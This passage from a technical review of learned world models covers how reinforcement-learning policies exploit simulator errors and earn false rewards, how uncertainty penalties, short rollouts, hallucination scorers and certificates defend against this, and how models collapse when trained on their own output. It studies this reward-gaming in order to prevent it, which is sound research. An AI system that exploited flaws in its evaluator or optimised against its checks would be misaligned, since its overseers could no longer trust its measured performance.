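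The process ends after about 50 rounds because the list of actions is finite, one trial reveals an action's true value, and every correction lasts. A robot arm has a continuous range of movements, so it can never try them all. The search for overrated movements ends only if correcting the prediction for one movement also corrects the predictions for similar ones. Neural networks generalise in this way, but retraining them also shifts predictions for movements that the new data don't cover. If every retraining drew fresh errors for all the uncorrected actions in the example, the simulator would still overrate the next choice by 2.2 after 50 corrections. If old corrections also faded, the process would never end. It can also restart if the world changes or the search becomes more powerful.

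### Reversed rankings and the safe horizon

A more accurate simulator reduces the damage but rarely rules it out. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines exploitation by rankings. Write J for a policy's real value and Ĵ for its simulated value. The simulator is exploitable if there are two policies A and B with

J(A) > J(B) and Ĵ(B) > Ĵ(A).

The paper proves that when policies can vary continuously, there is almost always a pair of policies where the second has a higher simulated value but a lower real value than the first. Any small policy change that raises the simulated value and lowers the real value produces such a pair. Ruling out every such change requires the two values to always rise and fall together, which means that the simulator ranks every policy correctly. The result holds even if the developer considers only nearly optimal policies, but the proof covers only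 worlds with finitely many states and actions.

A reversal may be too small to matter, so the paper also covers when both differences can exceed a tolerance ε. They cannot both exceed the maximum value error given by Lobel and Parr's bound. A rougher rule, for rewards between 0 and 1, is to keep the effective horizon below √(ε/δ), where δ is the share of probability that the simulator misplaces at each step. Under this rule, planning ten times further ahead at the same tolerance requires δ to be a hundred times smaller.

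Prediction accuracy alone doesn't determine whether a simulator ranks actions correctly. *Dual-Frontier* (2026) proves that an arbitrarily small prediction error can reverse the ranking of two actions. It also proves that a simulator can be completely wrong about transitions and still give every policy its correct value.

### Short branches from real states

Short rollouts from recorded real states limit compounding error and also make exploitation harder. *When to Trust Your Model* (Janner et al., 2019) describes the best-known version. The method trains several simulators on real-world data, runs the current policy in them for a few steps from each of many randomly drawn real states, and trains the policy on these rollouts.

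In many exploits, the policy must first steer the simulator into a strange state and then collect a false reward there. A short branch often ends before the policy reaches that reward, and the next branch starts from a state that really occurred. In experiments by Janner and colleagues, short branches combined with several simulators were enough to prevent exploitation.

This method teaches the policy less about distant consequences, which is why *Physical AI* (2026) calls it a compromise. It also does not prevent exploits that need only one step, as in the example with 100 actions. Still, *Dream-MPC* (2026) reports only small gaps between predicted and actual returns in a task where a two-link arm must swing upright. Its planner looks a short way ahead and makes a new plan after every step, so a wrong prediction affects little more than one movement.

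### Penalties for uncertainty

Another defence lowers the reward wherever the simulator is likely to be wrong. The policy trains on

r̃(s, a) = r̂(s, a) − λ u(s, a),

where r̂ is the simulated reward, u estimates the simulator's uncertainty and λ sets the strength of the penalty. In the example with 90 familiar and 10 rare actions, let u be the standard deviation of each action's error. With λ = 2, the planner picks a rare action about one time in five, down from almost always.

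That calculation assumes the planner knows how large the errors are. In practice, developers usually train an ensemble of simulators from different random starting points and measure how much they disagree. With M members, whose predictions f₁ to f_M have the average f̄, one common measure is

u(s, a) = (1/M) Σ |f_m(s, a) − f̄(s, a)|².

Averaging the members' predictions also reduces the overestimate. If five simulators make independent errors of standard deviation 1, averaging them cuts the overestimate when choosing among 100 equally good actions from 2.5 to 1.1. But members trained on the same data tend to make the same mistakes. If their errors have a correlation of 0.8, the overestimate is still 2.3, and the shared part of the error causes no disagreement between members.

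Singh (2026), in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, tested such a penalty in RWM-U, which simulates a four-legged robot using five members that share most of one network. Disagreement ranked errors well, with a rank correlation of 0.90 over 100 steps, but badly understated their size. If disagreement were an accurate standard deviation, 68% of errors would fall within it, but only 4.6% did. One cause is that the released code feeds every member the same averaged prediction at each step, which keeps their predictions from diverging. Letting each member continue from its own predictions raised the share to 33%. A larger λ can make up for a constant understatement, but this one varies with how far ahead the simulator predicts. Singh used data from one robot and one gait and trained no policy, so the effect on a policy remains unknown.

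Disagreement can also be a poor guide to error on behavior unlike the training data, where the policy most needs it. In one family of simulators, *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) found a correlation of 0.68 between disagreement and error on behavior similar to the training data, but only 0.03 on random behavior. Training several copies of a large video model also takes too much compute, so *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) trains an ensemble of small networks to predict the large model's internal state and uses their disagreement as a proxy.

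### Limits on how far the policy moves

Developers can also keep the policy close to one whose behavior the data cover. One way is to choose actions with probability

π(a | s) ∝ π_ref(a | s) exp(û(s, a)/β),

where π_ref is the reference policy and û is the simulated value. A small β makes the policy pick the highest simulated value, while a large β keeps it near the reference. An action that the reference never takes keeps a probability of zero, however good it looks.

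With 100 equally good actions, a reference policy that picks among them at random, and β = 2, the limit reduces the expected overestimate from 2.5 to about 0.5. If the actions' true values vary too, however, it also reduces the average real gain from 1.8 to about 0.5. The limit does more harm than good when all the estimates are equally unreliable, but it helps when unfamiliar actions have much larger errors than familiar ones, as they usually do.

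Many training methods also clip the ratio between an action's new and old probabilities, for instance to between 0.8 and 1.2. Clipping restrains each training step, but the policy can still change a lot over thousands of steps. Adding a penalty on the policy's distance from a fixed reference discourages it from drifting too far overall.

### False successes in robot training

Video simulators for robots can show a task succeeding when the same movements fail in reality. This error is particularly harmful because reinforcement learning then rewards the failing movements. In *WoVR*, Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe generated videos in which the gripper picks up an object that the real gripper fails to pick up. In their experiments, simulated success kept rising while real success lagged behind, until they retrained the simulator on attempts by the newer policy.

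In their version of short branches, some simulated attempts start just before the difficult part of the task. The simulator receives the first image of a recorded attempt, which fixes the layout of the scene, and four recorded images from shortly before the point where the original policy tends to fail. It can then simulate the decisive contact without first simulating the whole approach. The team sets this restart point once per task.

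Jiang and colleagues tested the full method on LIBERO, a collection of robot tasks in a physics engine, starting from a policy that had seen one demonstration per task. Average success rose from 40.5% to 69.5%, while reinforcement learning directly in the physics engine reached 44.6% with the same number of attempts (2,500). On a real Franka arm, success over three tasks rose from 51.1% to 80.0%, with 30 trials per task. The restarts account for a small part of the improvement. On two groups of LIBERO tasks, the method scored 82.5% with them and 79.7% without.

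Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HaWMPO*, a different team from the one that tested six robot simulators, trained a separate network to spot such errors. It looks at eight generated images, the robot's actions, the current image and the first image of the attempt, and gives a hallucination score H between 0 and 1. Its training targets come from comparing generated videos with real recordings of the same actions, using measures of depth, motion, visual features and image quality. During policy training, the reward R becomes

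R̂ = (1 − αH) R.

The method also clips policy changes and penalises distance from a reference policy. Chen and colleagues compared it with their own reproduction of WoVR, keeping the simulator fixed in both. With α = 0.3, the method averaged 63.7% success on three groups of LIBERO tasks, compared with 60.9% for WoVR and 48.7% for the original policy. It did worse than WoVR on one group, Goal (61.6% against 64.0%), but raising α to 1 brought its success there to 66.2%. The formula may explain this, because at α = 0.3 a completely false success still receives 70% of the full reward, while a failure shown as such receives nothing.

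On a real G1 robot, the method succeeded in 32 of 40 attempts, compared with 29 for WoVR and 27 for the original policy. Chance could easily produce these differences. The evidence for the scoring network is better. People judged 18 of 50 generated clips to be hallucinated, and the network gave the hallucinated clip a higher score than the faithful one in 94% of possible pairs. A score based on image quality alone did so in only 31% of pairs, which is worse than guessing, because the hallucinated clips tended to look better.

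### Plausible videos and poor decisions

In *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions*, Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model that generates good video is also good for planning. A video model generated a video of each candidate action's outcome, and a planner favoured the actions whose videos ended closest to the goal. The tasks included pushing blocks across a table, moving a jointed arm and kicking a ball in a gusty wind. They measured regret, which is how much worse the planner did than the best available action, on a scale where the best action scores 0 and a random action scores 1 on average.

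In the simulated block-pushing task, a standard measure of video quality had almost no correlation with regret among any one model's decisions. The 22% of decisions with the best videos by this measure had an average regret of 0.49, against 0.26 for the rest. The standard model produced more realistic videos than the team's own method, CURE, but had 3.1 times the regret.

CURE replaces video quality with a certificate. For the planner π and an alternative action b, it computes

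Cert(b) = û(π) − û(b) − ε̂ ‖α(b) − α(π)‖.

The first two terms give the simulated advantage of the planner over b. The last term subtracts an allowance for error. Here ε̂ is the model's error on real validation clips, and α compares how often a choice would occur with how often it occurred in the recordings. A choice that is rare in the recordings therefore needs a much larger simulated advantage to pass. In the block-pushing task, the 22% of decisions that passed had an average regret of 0.06, compared with 0.38 for the others. For a single decision, however, the certificate compares only actions that the data cover, so it cannot rule out a better action that nobody recorded.

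The study also shows when more search helps. When 5% of the recordings departed from the robot's default action, considering 128 candidates instead of 16 cut the regret of one specially trained model from 0.39 to 0.18. When only 0.5% did, the standard model's regret stayed at about 0.75 even with more search. Generating more videos per action didn't help either, because averaging removes random variation but not consistent error.

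Kim and colleagues then gathered 300 real clips under each of several data-collection rules and retrained the model on each set. Regret was 0.73 before this retraining.

| Where the new clips come from | Regret after retraining |
|---|---|
| Actions missing from the data | 0.29 |
| All actions equally | 0.31 |
| The action the model ranks best | 0.34 |
| Actions the model is most uncertain about | 0.38 |
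| More of the robot's usual behavior | 0.38 |

Testing the action the model rated highest, as an ordinary update round does, more than halved the regret. Filling gaps in the data worked better, probably because it also corrects the estimates for actions the model underrates. Testing all actions equally did nearly as well here only because almost every action lacked data.

### Can the training simulator certify the policy?

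Wang and colleagues argue that a model used to train a policy cannot by itself certify that policy, because the policy has adapted to the errors that the check should find. In the example with 100 actions, checking the planner's choice in the same simulator gives the same estimate, 2.5 too high, however many times the check is repeated.

A second simulator's estimate of the chosen action is right on average if its errors are unrelated to the first's. If the errors have a correlation of ρ, the estimate is too high by an average of 2.5ρ, or 2.0 when ρ is 0.8. A separately trained model is therefore a useful check only to the extent that its errors differ from the first's, and separate training on the same recordings doesn't guarantee that. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) adds that a learned judge is another model whose errors, calibration and exposure to test data need checking.

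An ensemble that shapes the policy's reward has another weakness as a check, because the policy also adapts to mistakes that all the ensemble's members share. The same applies to HaWMPO's hallucination scorer. A model kept out of training avoids this problem, and developers can also use a frozen one to check predictions while the robot works. But if they repeatedly revise the policy until it passes, they are optimising against that model too. Disagreement that ranks errors correctly, as in Singh's test, can guide training even if it understates their size fifteenfold, but a certificate requires an upper bound on their size.

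A training simulator can still contribute to a certificate if real data limit its error. CURE does this with validation clips. *Dual-Frontier* describes a more general approach, which approves a new policy only if it beats the old one in every one of a set of possible worlds. The guarantee is only as good as the evidence that the real world belongs to that set.

Such evidence can require many real episodes. Ariq and Ahmad used their simulator to decide which policies to compare, then tested those policies on real outcomes that neither the simulator nor the policies had trained on. With 64 real episodes per decision, they could certify the winner in 13% of cases in the running task and in none in the walking task, partly because their statistical limits were very cautious. The tests still improved the choice of policy, cutting the average shortfall in the walking task from 0.069 to 0.018.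 A method that ignored the simulator and used all 64 episodes to compare policies directly did better, at 0.012. With only 16 episodes, using the simulator was slightly better, at 0.032 against 0.036.

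## Training a simulator on its own output

Real trials are slow, but a simulator can produce thousands of rollouts overnight, so a developer may add some of those rollouts to the simulator's training data. The next version then learns the previous version's predictions as if they had happened.

This differs from hallucinated replay and self-forcing, which use the simulator's output only as input. Here the output is also the training target.

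Most research on this kind of loop concerns models that generate text or images. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov et al., 2024) defines model collapse as a degenerative process in which one generation's output pollutes the next generation's training set. In early collapse, the model loses information about rare cases, the tails of the distribution. In late collapse, it converges to a distribution that hardly resembles the original, often with much less variance. A robot simulator might stop showing rare failures such as a slipping scoop in early collapse, and might show every attempt unfolding in nearly the same way in late collapse.

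Shumailov and colleagues trace collapse to three sources of error:

- **Finite samples.** A batch of rollouts can miss rare events by chance. This is the main source, and it disappears only as the batch becomes infinitely large.
- **A limited model class.** A block balanced on an edge may fall left or right. A simulator that can only express a single bell curve will put most of the probability in the middle, where the block never lands. On its own, this error does all its damage in the first round, because the next version can represent exactly what the last one produced.
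- **Imperfect training.** The training procedure or its objective may favour some answers over others, even with unlimited data and a large enough network.

### A shrinking Gaussian and a vanishing failure

Suppose a simulator predicts how far a pushed block slides, using a normal distribution. In each round it draws 100 samples from its own prediction, and the next version fits a new normal distribution to them by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the mean and variance that make those samples most probable. The fitted variance is the average squared distance from the samples' own mean. Samples lie closer to their own mean than to the mean of the distribution they came from, so the fit is slightly too narrow. On average,

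σ²(k) = (1 − 1/100)^k σ²(0),

which leaves 37% of the variance after 100 rounds.

The average variance across runs understates the typical loss, because a few runs whose variance grew by chance pull it up. In the median run, only about 13% of the original variance is left after the 100 rounds. The centre of the distribution also moves, typically by about 0.8 of the original standard deviation. The simulator's predictions therefore end up too narrow and centred in the wrong place.

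Statisticians often remove the bias by dividing by 99 instead of 100. The average variance then stays at its original value in every round, but the median still falls to about 36% of that value after 100 rounds. Shumailov and colleagues prove that even with this correction, the variance tends to zero with probability one. Ott's master's thesis, *Context Collapse* (2025), proves similar results for Gaussian fitting and regression, and finds that collapse occurs unless the data grow fast enough or developers keep the old data. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) argues that researchers should study single runs, because nobody can afford to train many sequences of large models and average them. A laboratory with one simulator also has only a single run.

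Suppose the scoop slips in 1% of rollouts, and the next simulator trains on a batch of 100. The probability that the batch contains no slips is 0.99^100, which is again 37%. A simulator trained only on such a batch has no examples of the slip to learn from. If it starts from the previous version's weights, it may still produce a slip occasionally, but nothing in the data reinforces this.

A slip that appears in one batch can be lost in the next. If every version reproduces the exact share of slips in its training batch, this risk builds up as follows.

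| Update rounds | Chance that slips have disappeared |
|---|---|
| 1 | 37% |
| 2 | 53% |
| 5 | 73% |
| 10 | 84% |

In the long run the chance reaches 99%. In the remaining 1% of runs, the simulator ends up showing nothing but slips.

Larger batches are more likely to include rare events, but the batch size needed rises sharply as the events become rarer. A 95% chance of catching at least one slip requires 299 rollouts if slips occur in 1% of them, and about 30,000 if they occur in one in 10,000. A simulator that no longer generates failures will show false successes, as Ctrl-World did before its retraining.

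### Replacing old data or keeping them

Both examples keep only the newest batch of data. Shumailov and colleagues tested something close to this on OPT-125m, a small language model. They fine-tuned it on Wikipedia text, had it continue each passage of that text, trained the next version on the continuations, and repeated the process. Later versions were worse at predicting real text. When each round also included a random 10% of the original text, predictions worsened only slightly.

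Training without the original text did limited damage. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues point out in *Position* (2025) that in a 2023 version of the experiment, perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, levelled off at 12.5% to 50% above the first model's. The experiment also mixed the effects of limited sample size and beam search. Beam search, which generated the continuations, looks for highly probable text instead of drawing at random, so it disadvantaged rare text however large the sample.

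*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens when developers keep the real data and every synthetic batch. Its mathematical example is linear regression, where the true output is a weighted sum of d inputs plus noise of variance σ². The first model trains on N real examples. In each later round, the current model labels another N inputs, with fresh noise added, and the next model trains on the real data and all the synthetic batches so far.

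If each batch replaces the last, the expected squared error of the k-th model is

E(k) = k σ²d/(N − d − 1).

Every round adds the same error and none of it goes away, so this is a loop gain of exactly one.

If the batches accumulate, the k-th model trains on k batches of equal size, and its weights are the average of what each batch would give alone. Write w(k) for those weights and ε(k) for the sampling error of the newest batch. Then

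w(k) = w(k−1) + ε(k)/k.

The newest batch makes up only 1/k of the data, so it shifts the weights by only 1/k of its error. Squaring the errors and adding them gives

E(k) = σ²d/(N − d − 1) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/k²) ≤ (π²/6) σ²d/(N − d − 1).

Since π²/6 is about 1.64, the error is never more than 64% above that of the first model, which was trained only on real data. The table uses d = 10, N = 111 and σ² = 1. Its middle column covers a variant that Gerstgrasser and colleagues also analyse, in which each batch replaces the last but batch size grows in proportion to the round number.

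| Model | Replacement | Replacement, growing batches | Accumulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 10th | 1.0 | 0.29 | 0.155 |
| 100th | 10 | 0.52 | 0.163 |
| 1,000th | 100 | 0.75 | 0.164 |

The middle column never levels off because it grows like a logarithm. *Preventing Model Collapse via Contraction-Conditioned Neural Filters* (Han, Liang and colleagues, 2025) summarises a result by Xu and colleagues that batch size must grow faster than the round number to prevent collapse under replacement. If batch size grew as the round number to the power 1.5, the hundredth batch would be 1,000 times as large as the first.

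Accumulation limits the error but does not correct it. In the formula for w(k), the previous weights carry over in full, so the loop gain is still one and an error in the first simulator remains indefinitely. The total error stays bounded because each round adds less than the one before.

The bound also requires the noise to average to zero. Suppose every synthetic batch is off by the same amount b, for example because the simulator always makes blocks slide slightly too far. If the earlier data is kept, these shifts add up to b(1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/k), which grows without limit. The total is 4.2b at the 100th model and 6.5b at the 1,000th. If each batch replaces the earlier data, the totals are 99b and 999b, so keeping the data still slows the drift greatly.

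Gerstgrasser and colleagues found broadly the same pattern in neural networks. They trained language models of 9 to 125 million parameters on short children's stories, which served as the real data although GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written them. Replacing the training data with model output each round raised the error on held-out stories, while adding the output to the existing data kept the error level or lowered it. The size of the training set alone doesn't explain the difference, because purely synthetic sets of the same growing size still made the models worse, though more slowly. The error of a model of molecular shapes also stayed roughly level over eight rounds of accumulating data.

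For an image model trained on photographs of celebrities, error still rose when generated images were added to the training data, though much more slowly than when they replaced it. The generated faces kept major variations such as gender but seemed to lose details such as glasses and accessories. This is the more worrying result for a simulator, because it could lose rare failures in the same way while still reproducing common behavior.

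*Collapse or Thrive* reports the same contrast between replacement and accumulation in Gaussian estimation, in a more flexible method of density estimation, and in the fine-tuning of language models. Barzilai and Shamir (2025), in *When Models Don't Collapse*, prove that for a much wider class of models fitted by maximum likelihood, accumulation keeps every round's model close to the truth with high probability, even as the share of real data tends to zero. This requires the number of samples per round to be at least a power of the logarithm of the number of rounds.

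Their proof needs regularity conditions. One is that every model in the family allows the same set of outcomes, which rules out a simulator that gives a slip zero probability. Barzilai and Shamir believe that neural networks mostly satisfy the conditions, at least approximately. The theorem also assumes that training finds the exact best fit, although in their tests the results still held despite small optimisation errors.

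### Can a small share of synthetic data do harm?

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, reach a gloomier conclusion, also starting from linear regression. They mix real data with a share p of synthetic data, whose underlying weights differ from the true ones by δ. With unlimited data, the fitted weights converge to a weighted average of the two, which is off by pδ. When the inputs have unit variance, the squared error therefore levels off at about

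p²|δ|²,

however much more of the same mixture the developer collects. Dohmatob and colleagues conclude that even 1% of synthetic data can stop larger datasets from improving a model. Giving the synthetic examples less weight doesn't remove the problem unless their weight falls to almost nothing.

The harm can also be small. At p = 1%, the formula gives a floor of one ten-thousandth of the error from training on synthetic data alone. In the regression example with 10 inputs and |δ|² = 1, ordinary sampling error exceeds this floor until the dataset has about 100,000 examples. A team with a few hundred robot attempts would not notice the floor, but a company that trains a video model on a very large archive might.

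In their theory, poor synthetic data harm larger models more, until the number of parameters exceeds the number of examples. Beyond that point, making the model larger can reduce the harm but not eliminate it. They report supporting experiments on image networks and on GPT-2 models trained on short stories. *A Tale of Tails*, an earlier paper by Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), also describes models that lose skills as the synthetic share grows, with tests on an arithmetic task and on text from Llama 2.

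These results are compatible with those of Gerstgrasser and colleagues because the two papers make different assumptions about the synthetic data. In the accumulation proof, larger batches improve the synthetic data because the models that generate it have been fitted to more examples. *Strong Model Collapse* keeps the gap δ fixed as the dataset grows. Which assumption fits a given simulator depends on why the simulator is wrong. More data will reduce errors from small samples, but not errors from a camera that can't see behind the bowl.

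The two groups also mean different things by collapse. Schaeffer and colleagues annotated 28 papers and found eight definitions, including any increase in error, error that grows without limit, vanishing variance, lost rare cases, and invented data. In one experiment, an image model's error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The researchers who ran it called this collapse because the error had risen, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues said the model had avoided collapse because the error had stopped rising. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) notes that the field still has no general definition.

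Schaeffer, also a lead author of the accumulation study, and his colleagues argue that the most alarming predictions come from unrealistic experiments. Many of these experiments delete all earlier data after every round, whereas Meta's training sets for its Llama models grew from 1.4 trillion to 15 trillion tokens over three generations. The researchers still consider the loss of rare cases a serious threat.

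Their objection is weaker for some simulators. A robot system with a fixed amount of storage may delete its oldest recordings to make room for new ones, which is much closer to replacement than to the way companies train language models. If some of the new data is synthetic, the share of real data can fall to zero.

### How fresh data remove old errors

Fresh real data can bring the loop gain below one, which accumulation can't do. In *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models*, Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan (2026) calculate how fast this happens for diffusion models, which generate images and video by removing noise in small steps. Many video simulators work this way. In each round of their loop, a share α of the training data is new and real, and the rest comes from the current model. The training procedure doesn't distinguish between the two.

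Let p be the real distribution and p̂ the model's. The paper measures the gap between them by the χ² divergence D, which is the average of (p̂/p − 1)² over real cases. The mixed training distribution is q = αp + (1 − α)p̂, so

q/p − 1 = (1 − α)(p̂/p − 1).

Squaring both sides shows that mixing multiplies D by (1 − α)². Training on the mixture then adds new error. Let ε² be the total error in the model's noise-removal steps, and let η, between 0 and 1, be the share of it that is visible in the finished output. For small errors, the divergence between the new model and its training mixture lies between

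¼ηε² − Cε⁴ and 4ε² + cε⁴,

where C and c are constants. An error made m rounds ago therefore counts for only (1 − α)^(2m) of its original size. The last column below applies the loop-gain equation to a loop that adds the same error every round. It is a rough guide, because the theorem fixes these quantities only up to constant factors.

| Fresh share α | Gain per round | Error left after 10 rounds | Steady total, in units of one round's error |
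|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.81 | 12% | 5.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | about one millionth | 1.3 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | practically none | 1.0 |

Tests over 20 rounds on a mixture of five Gaussians in ten dimensions matched this pattern, and tests on small images of clothing gave similar results. The distribution stayed stable with 90% fresh data but spread out with 10%, so collapse can occur without a loss of variety.

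The proof assumes that each round's errors are small and partly visible in the output, that a few unusual noise-removal paths don't account for most of the error, and that the model rarely generates things that almost never occur in reality. A robot simulator that hallucinates successful grasps might break the last condition. The formula for the discounted sum also requires the errors of all rounds to have a finite total, so training must keep getting more accurate. If ε² never falls below some fixed level, Khelifa and colleagues prove instead that D keeps returning to at least about

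αηε²/(16(1 + (1 − α)²)).

This lower limit guarantees some lasting error but gives little indication of how large that error is. The limit increases with α, although more fresh data helped in the experiments.

D can also stay small when the simulator no longer produces a rare failure. If it stops showing the 1% of rollouts in which the scoop slips, D rises by only about 0.01. Fresh data may take a while to restore the slips, because a batch may not contain any. With α = 0.1, a batch of 100 contains ten real rollouts, and the chance that at least one shows a slip is just under 10%. With α = 0.5, the chance is 39%.

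### Models that learn from one another

A simulator may also learn from other models' output. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (Wu, Zhou and Su, 2026) represents this as a network with an arrow from each model to every model that trains on its output. A source that never changes is stable, whether it is a supply of natural data or a frozen model trained on natural data. A model is unstable if no stable source reaches it, directly or through other models. Wu and colleagues prove that a model collapses if and only if it is unstable or receives data, directly or indirectly, from an unstable model.

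Collapse here means that the model's error grows without bound relative to the error it would have had with the same amount of natural data. This happens when a simulator trains only on its own output, but not when it also trains on natural data or when it learns entirely from a frozen teacher.

A model can collapse even when it has plenty of natural data. If three simulators train only on one another, they collapse, and so does a fourth that takes 99% of its data from the real world and 1% from one of the three. In another of the paper's examples, a chain of students begins with a frozen teacher, and none of them collapses. If the teacher starts training on one student's output, the teacher and all the students collapse, even though one of them also trains on natural data.

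The theorem describes an infinite number of rounds, and the practical effect can be tiny. In the earlier regression example, a model under replacement has an error of 10 after 100 rounds. If a neighbour takes 1% of its data from this model, one ten-thousandth of that error, or 0.001, passes to the neighbour, while the neighbour's own sampling noise adds 0.1. The error passed on would take about 10,000 rounds to reach 0.1.

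For linear regression, Wu and colleagues assume that each arrow supplies at least a fixed share of the receiver's data, that the noise in different rounds is independent, and that batch sizes grow more slowly than the number of rounds. To prove that the other models are safe, they also assume that all the models would do comparably well on natural data. They extend the result to many other kinds of fitted model, but only in the limit of very large samples. All the models must also be learning the same thing, so the theorem doesn't directly cover a simulator that trains alongside a policy or a scoring network.

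Synthetic labels can do damage before the main model is trained, when a pipeline chooses which inputs to keep. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) tests this on a dataset with 71 observations and 4,088 gene measurements, where each generation of a model labels the data for the next. Over the generations, three standard selection methods chose genes that differed more and more from those they chose with real labels, and models that used these genes predicted less well even after retraining on real labels. Keeping all the earlier data avoids the problem only if the pooled labels still rank the relevant inputs above the irrelevant ones; if they don't, more data makes the wrong ranking more certain.

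Simulators that compress camera images into a short list of numbers may face a similar risk. If the compression step drops a fold in a tissue, training the prediction step later cannot restore it.

### When a filter helps

Developers can also filter synthetic rollouts before training on them. Suppose a filter accepts a fraction *a* of faithful rollouts and a fraction *b* of false ones. Each pass then multiplies the odds that a rollout is false by *b*/*a*. If 20% of the rollouts are false, and the filter accepts 90% of the faithful ones and 30% of the false ones, 7.7% of the accepted rollouts are false. If the next simulator reproduces that share and the filter works equally well, a second pass reduces it to 2.7%. The ratio *b*/*a* is therefore the loop gain for false rollouts, apart from any new errors that training adds.

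An outside verifier, such as a physics check, a person, or a measurement on the real table, can keep this ratio well below one. A simulator that judges its own output lacks this advantage because it tends to rate its own mistakes as plausible. The ratio can then exceed one, as it probably would have if HaWMPO had filtered its robot videos by image quality.

Selecting samples by the model's own confidence also narrows the data, even when every rollout is faithful. Suppose the Gaussian simulator discards the 5% of its samples that it considers least probable. The remaining samples have 76% of the original variance, and after ten rounds 6% is left. Sampling error from finite batches took more than 100 rounds to cause a comparable loss in a typical run, and larger batches would have slowed that loss. Larger batches don't help here, because the selection rule removes the least probable 5% of a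 batch of any size.

Sampling at a low temperature has a similar effect. Temperature is a setting in language models, and values below one make the most probable outputs even more common. For a Gaussian, a temperature of 0.9 multiplies the variance by 0.9 each round, leaving 35% of the original variance after ten rounds. In the replacement experiments by Gerstgrasser and colleagues, error rose faster at a temperature of 0.3 than at 1.0. The survey *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) also concludes that biases from selection, sampling settings and self-labelling tend to grow over successive rounds.

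An outside verifier can also narrow the data if it rejects valid but unusual cases. Suppose it accepts 90% of ordinary faithful rollouts but only 60% of faithful rollouts that contain a slip. The odds of a slip then fall by a third each round, and slips that began as 1% of the data make up less than 0.02% after ten rounds. A filter that keeps only successes makes sense for training a policy, as in the table-top loop, but it would remove every failure from a simulator's training data in a single round.

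Han and colleagues train a neural network as the filter. Some of the data carry labels from a person or a machine that mark good samples. The network learns to select samples so that the next model's parameters move closer to those estimated from the good ones. In their equation,

e(t+1) = (1 − B) e(t) + ξ(t),

where e is the error, B the strength of the pull and ξ new noise. They state that this prevents collapse even with batches of constant size. Their proof, however, assumes that the noise shrinks to zero, which normally requires growing batches. With constant noise, the pull would still keep the error bounded but wouldn't remove it. The pull is also towards the labelled samples, so any bias in the labels becomes a bias in the model.

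Filtering cannot restore events that the simulator has stopped generating. If the simulator no longer produces slips, the rollouts that pass even a perfect verifier will be accurate but contain no slips. Only new real data, old recordings or deliberately constructed examples can bring slips back.

### The missing tests on simulators that take actions

Almost all the experiments above involve text, still images or simple statistical models, with molecules and gene data as the main exceptions. None repeatedly retrains an action-conditioned simulator on its own rollouts. Most robot systems retrain their simulators only on real trajectories, so they don't test this either.

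The regression results are probably the closest match for simulators, because a simulator predicts an outcome from a given state and action, just as a regression model predicts an output from given inputs. When physics largely determines the outcome, sampling noise is small and there is less variety to lose than in text. Consistent errors then matter more, and accumulating data slows these errors but doesn't stop them.

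Actions also make gaps in the data more likely. Twenty kinds of state and 10 kinds of action give 200 combinations. If each rollout tests one at random, a batch of 100 rollouts has a 61% chance of missing any given combination. A policy doesn't choose at random, so it will miss some combinations almost every time. The videos could stay sharp and varied while the simulator gradually stopped responding correctly to unusual actions, and the usual measures of image quality would not detect this.

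A loop that settles down can also be unsafe. *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks* describes a mathematical model in which successive learners, each training on generated data, can settle on a stable, well-structured dataset. That may be useful for a language, because its users can agree on any regular system, but a simulator that settled on rules tidier than those of the real table would be wrong.

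In a direct test, researchers would train several copies of one simulator on the same real recordings, then retrain them for at least ten rounds, varying the share of synthetic rollouts and whether the old data is kept. They would compare every version's predictions with real outcomes for the same actions, and count rare failures separately. They could run the first trials in a physics engine, where the true outcomes are easy to obtain.

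## Learning from outcomes the system has changed

Fresh recordings of real events keep a simulator from drifting on its own output, but they work less well if the system's predictions changed the events before anyone recorded them. For example, a hospital's records may correctly show that a patient survived. But if doctors intervened because a model predicted death, the next model can learn little from that survival about how dangerous the condition was.

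Researchers call a prediction performative when it changes the outcome it is meant to predict. Some performative predictions are self-defeating, meaning that they make the predicted outcome less likely. In an example from *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2021), a high influenza forecast prompts widespread vaccination, few people fall ill, and a model fitted to that season's data makes the vaccine look unnecessary. Others are self-fulfilling. In an example from *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020), a bank expects a customer to default and charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

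A self-defeating prediction makes a correct model look wrong, so retraining on the outcome teaches the model to stop giving a correct warning. If the prediction was self-fulfilling, the outcome matches it even though the model may have been wrong, and retraining reinforces any mistake.

The table-top robot's simulator is partly protected because it receives the action as an input. If the policy grips a cup more gently, the recording includes the gentler grip. Most risk scores in hospitals and banks lack this protection because they predict an outcome from a person's characteristics and leave out what anyone does about it.

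### A risk score that undoes itself

Suppose a group of similar patients has a 40% risk of a dangerous complication. Treatment halves the risk, and doctors treat anyone whose predicted risk exceeds 30%. The hospital fits its first risk score to records from before the score existed, then refits it after each round of patients, using that round's records.

| Round | Score in use | Do doctors treat? | Share with the complication |
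|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | yes | 20% |
| 2 | 20% | no | 40% |
| 3 | 40% | yes | 20% |
| 4 | 20% | no | 40% |

Every score matches its training data exactly but is wrong by 20 percentage points once doctors use it. Larger samples and better measurements would not help, because the records contain no mistakes. On average, 30% of patients have the complication, compared with 20% if doctors had kept using the first score.

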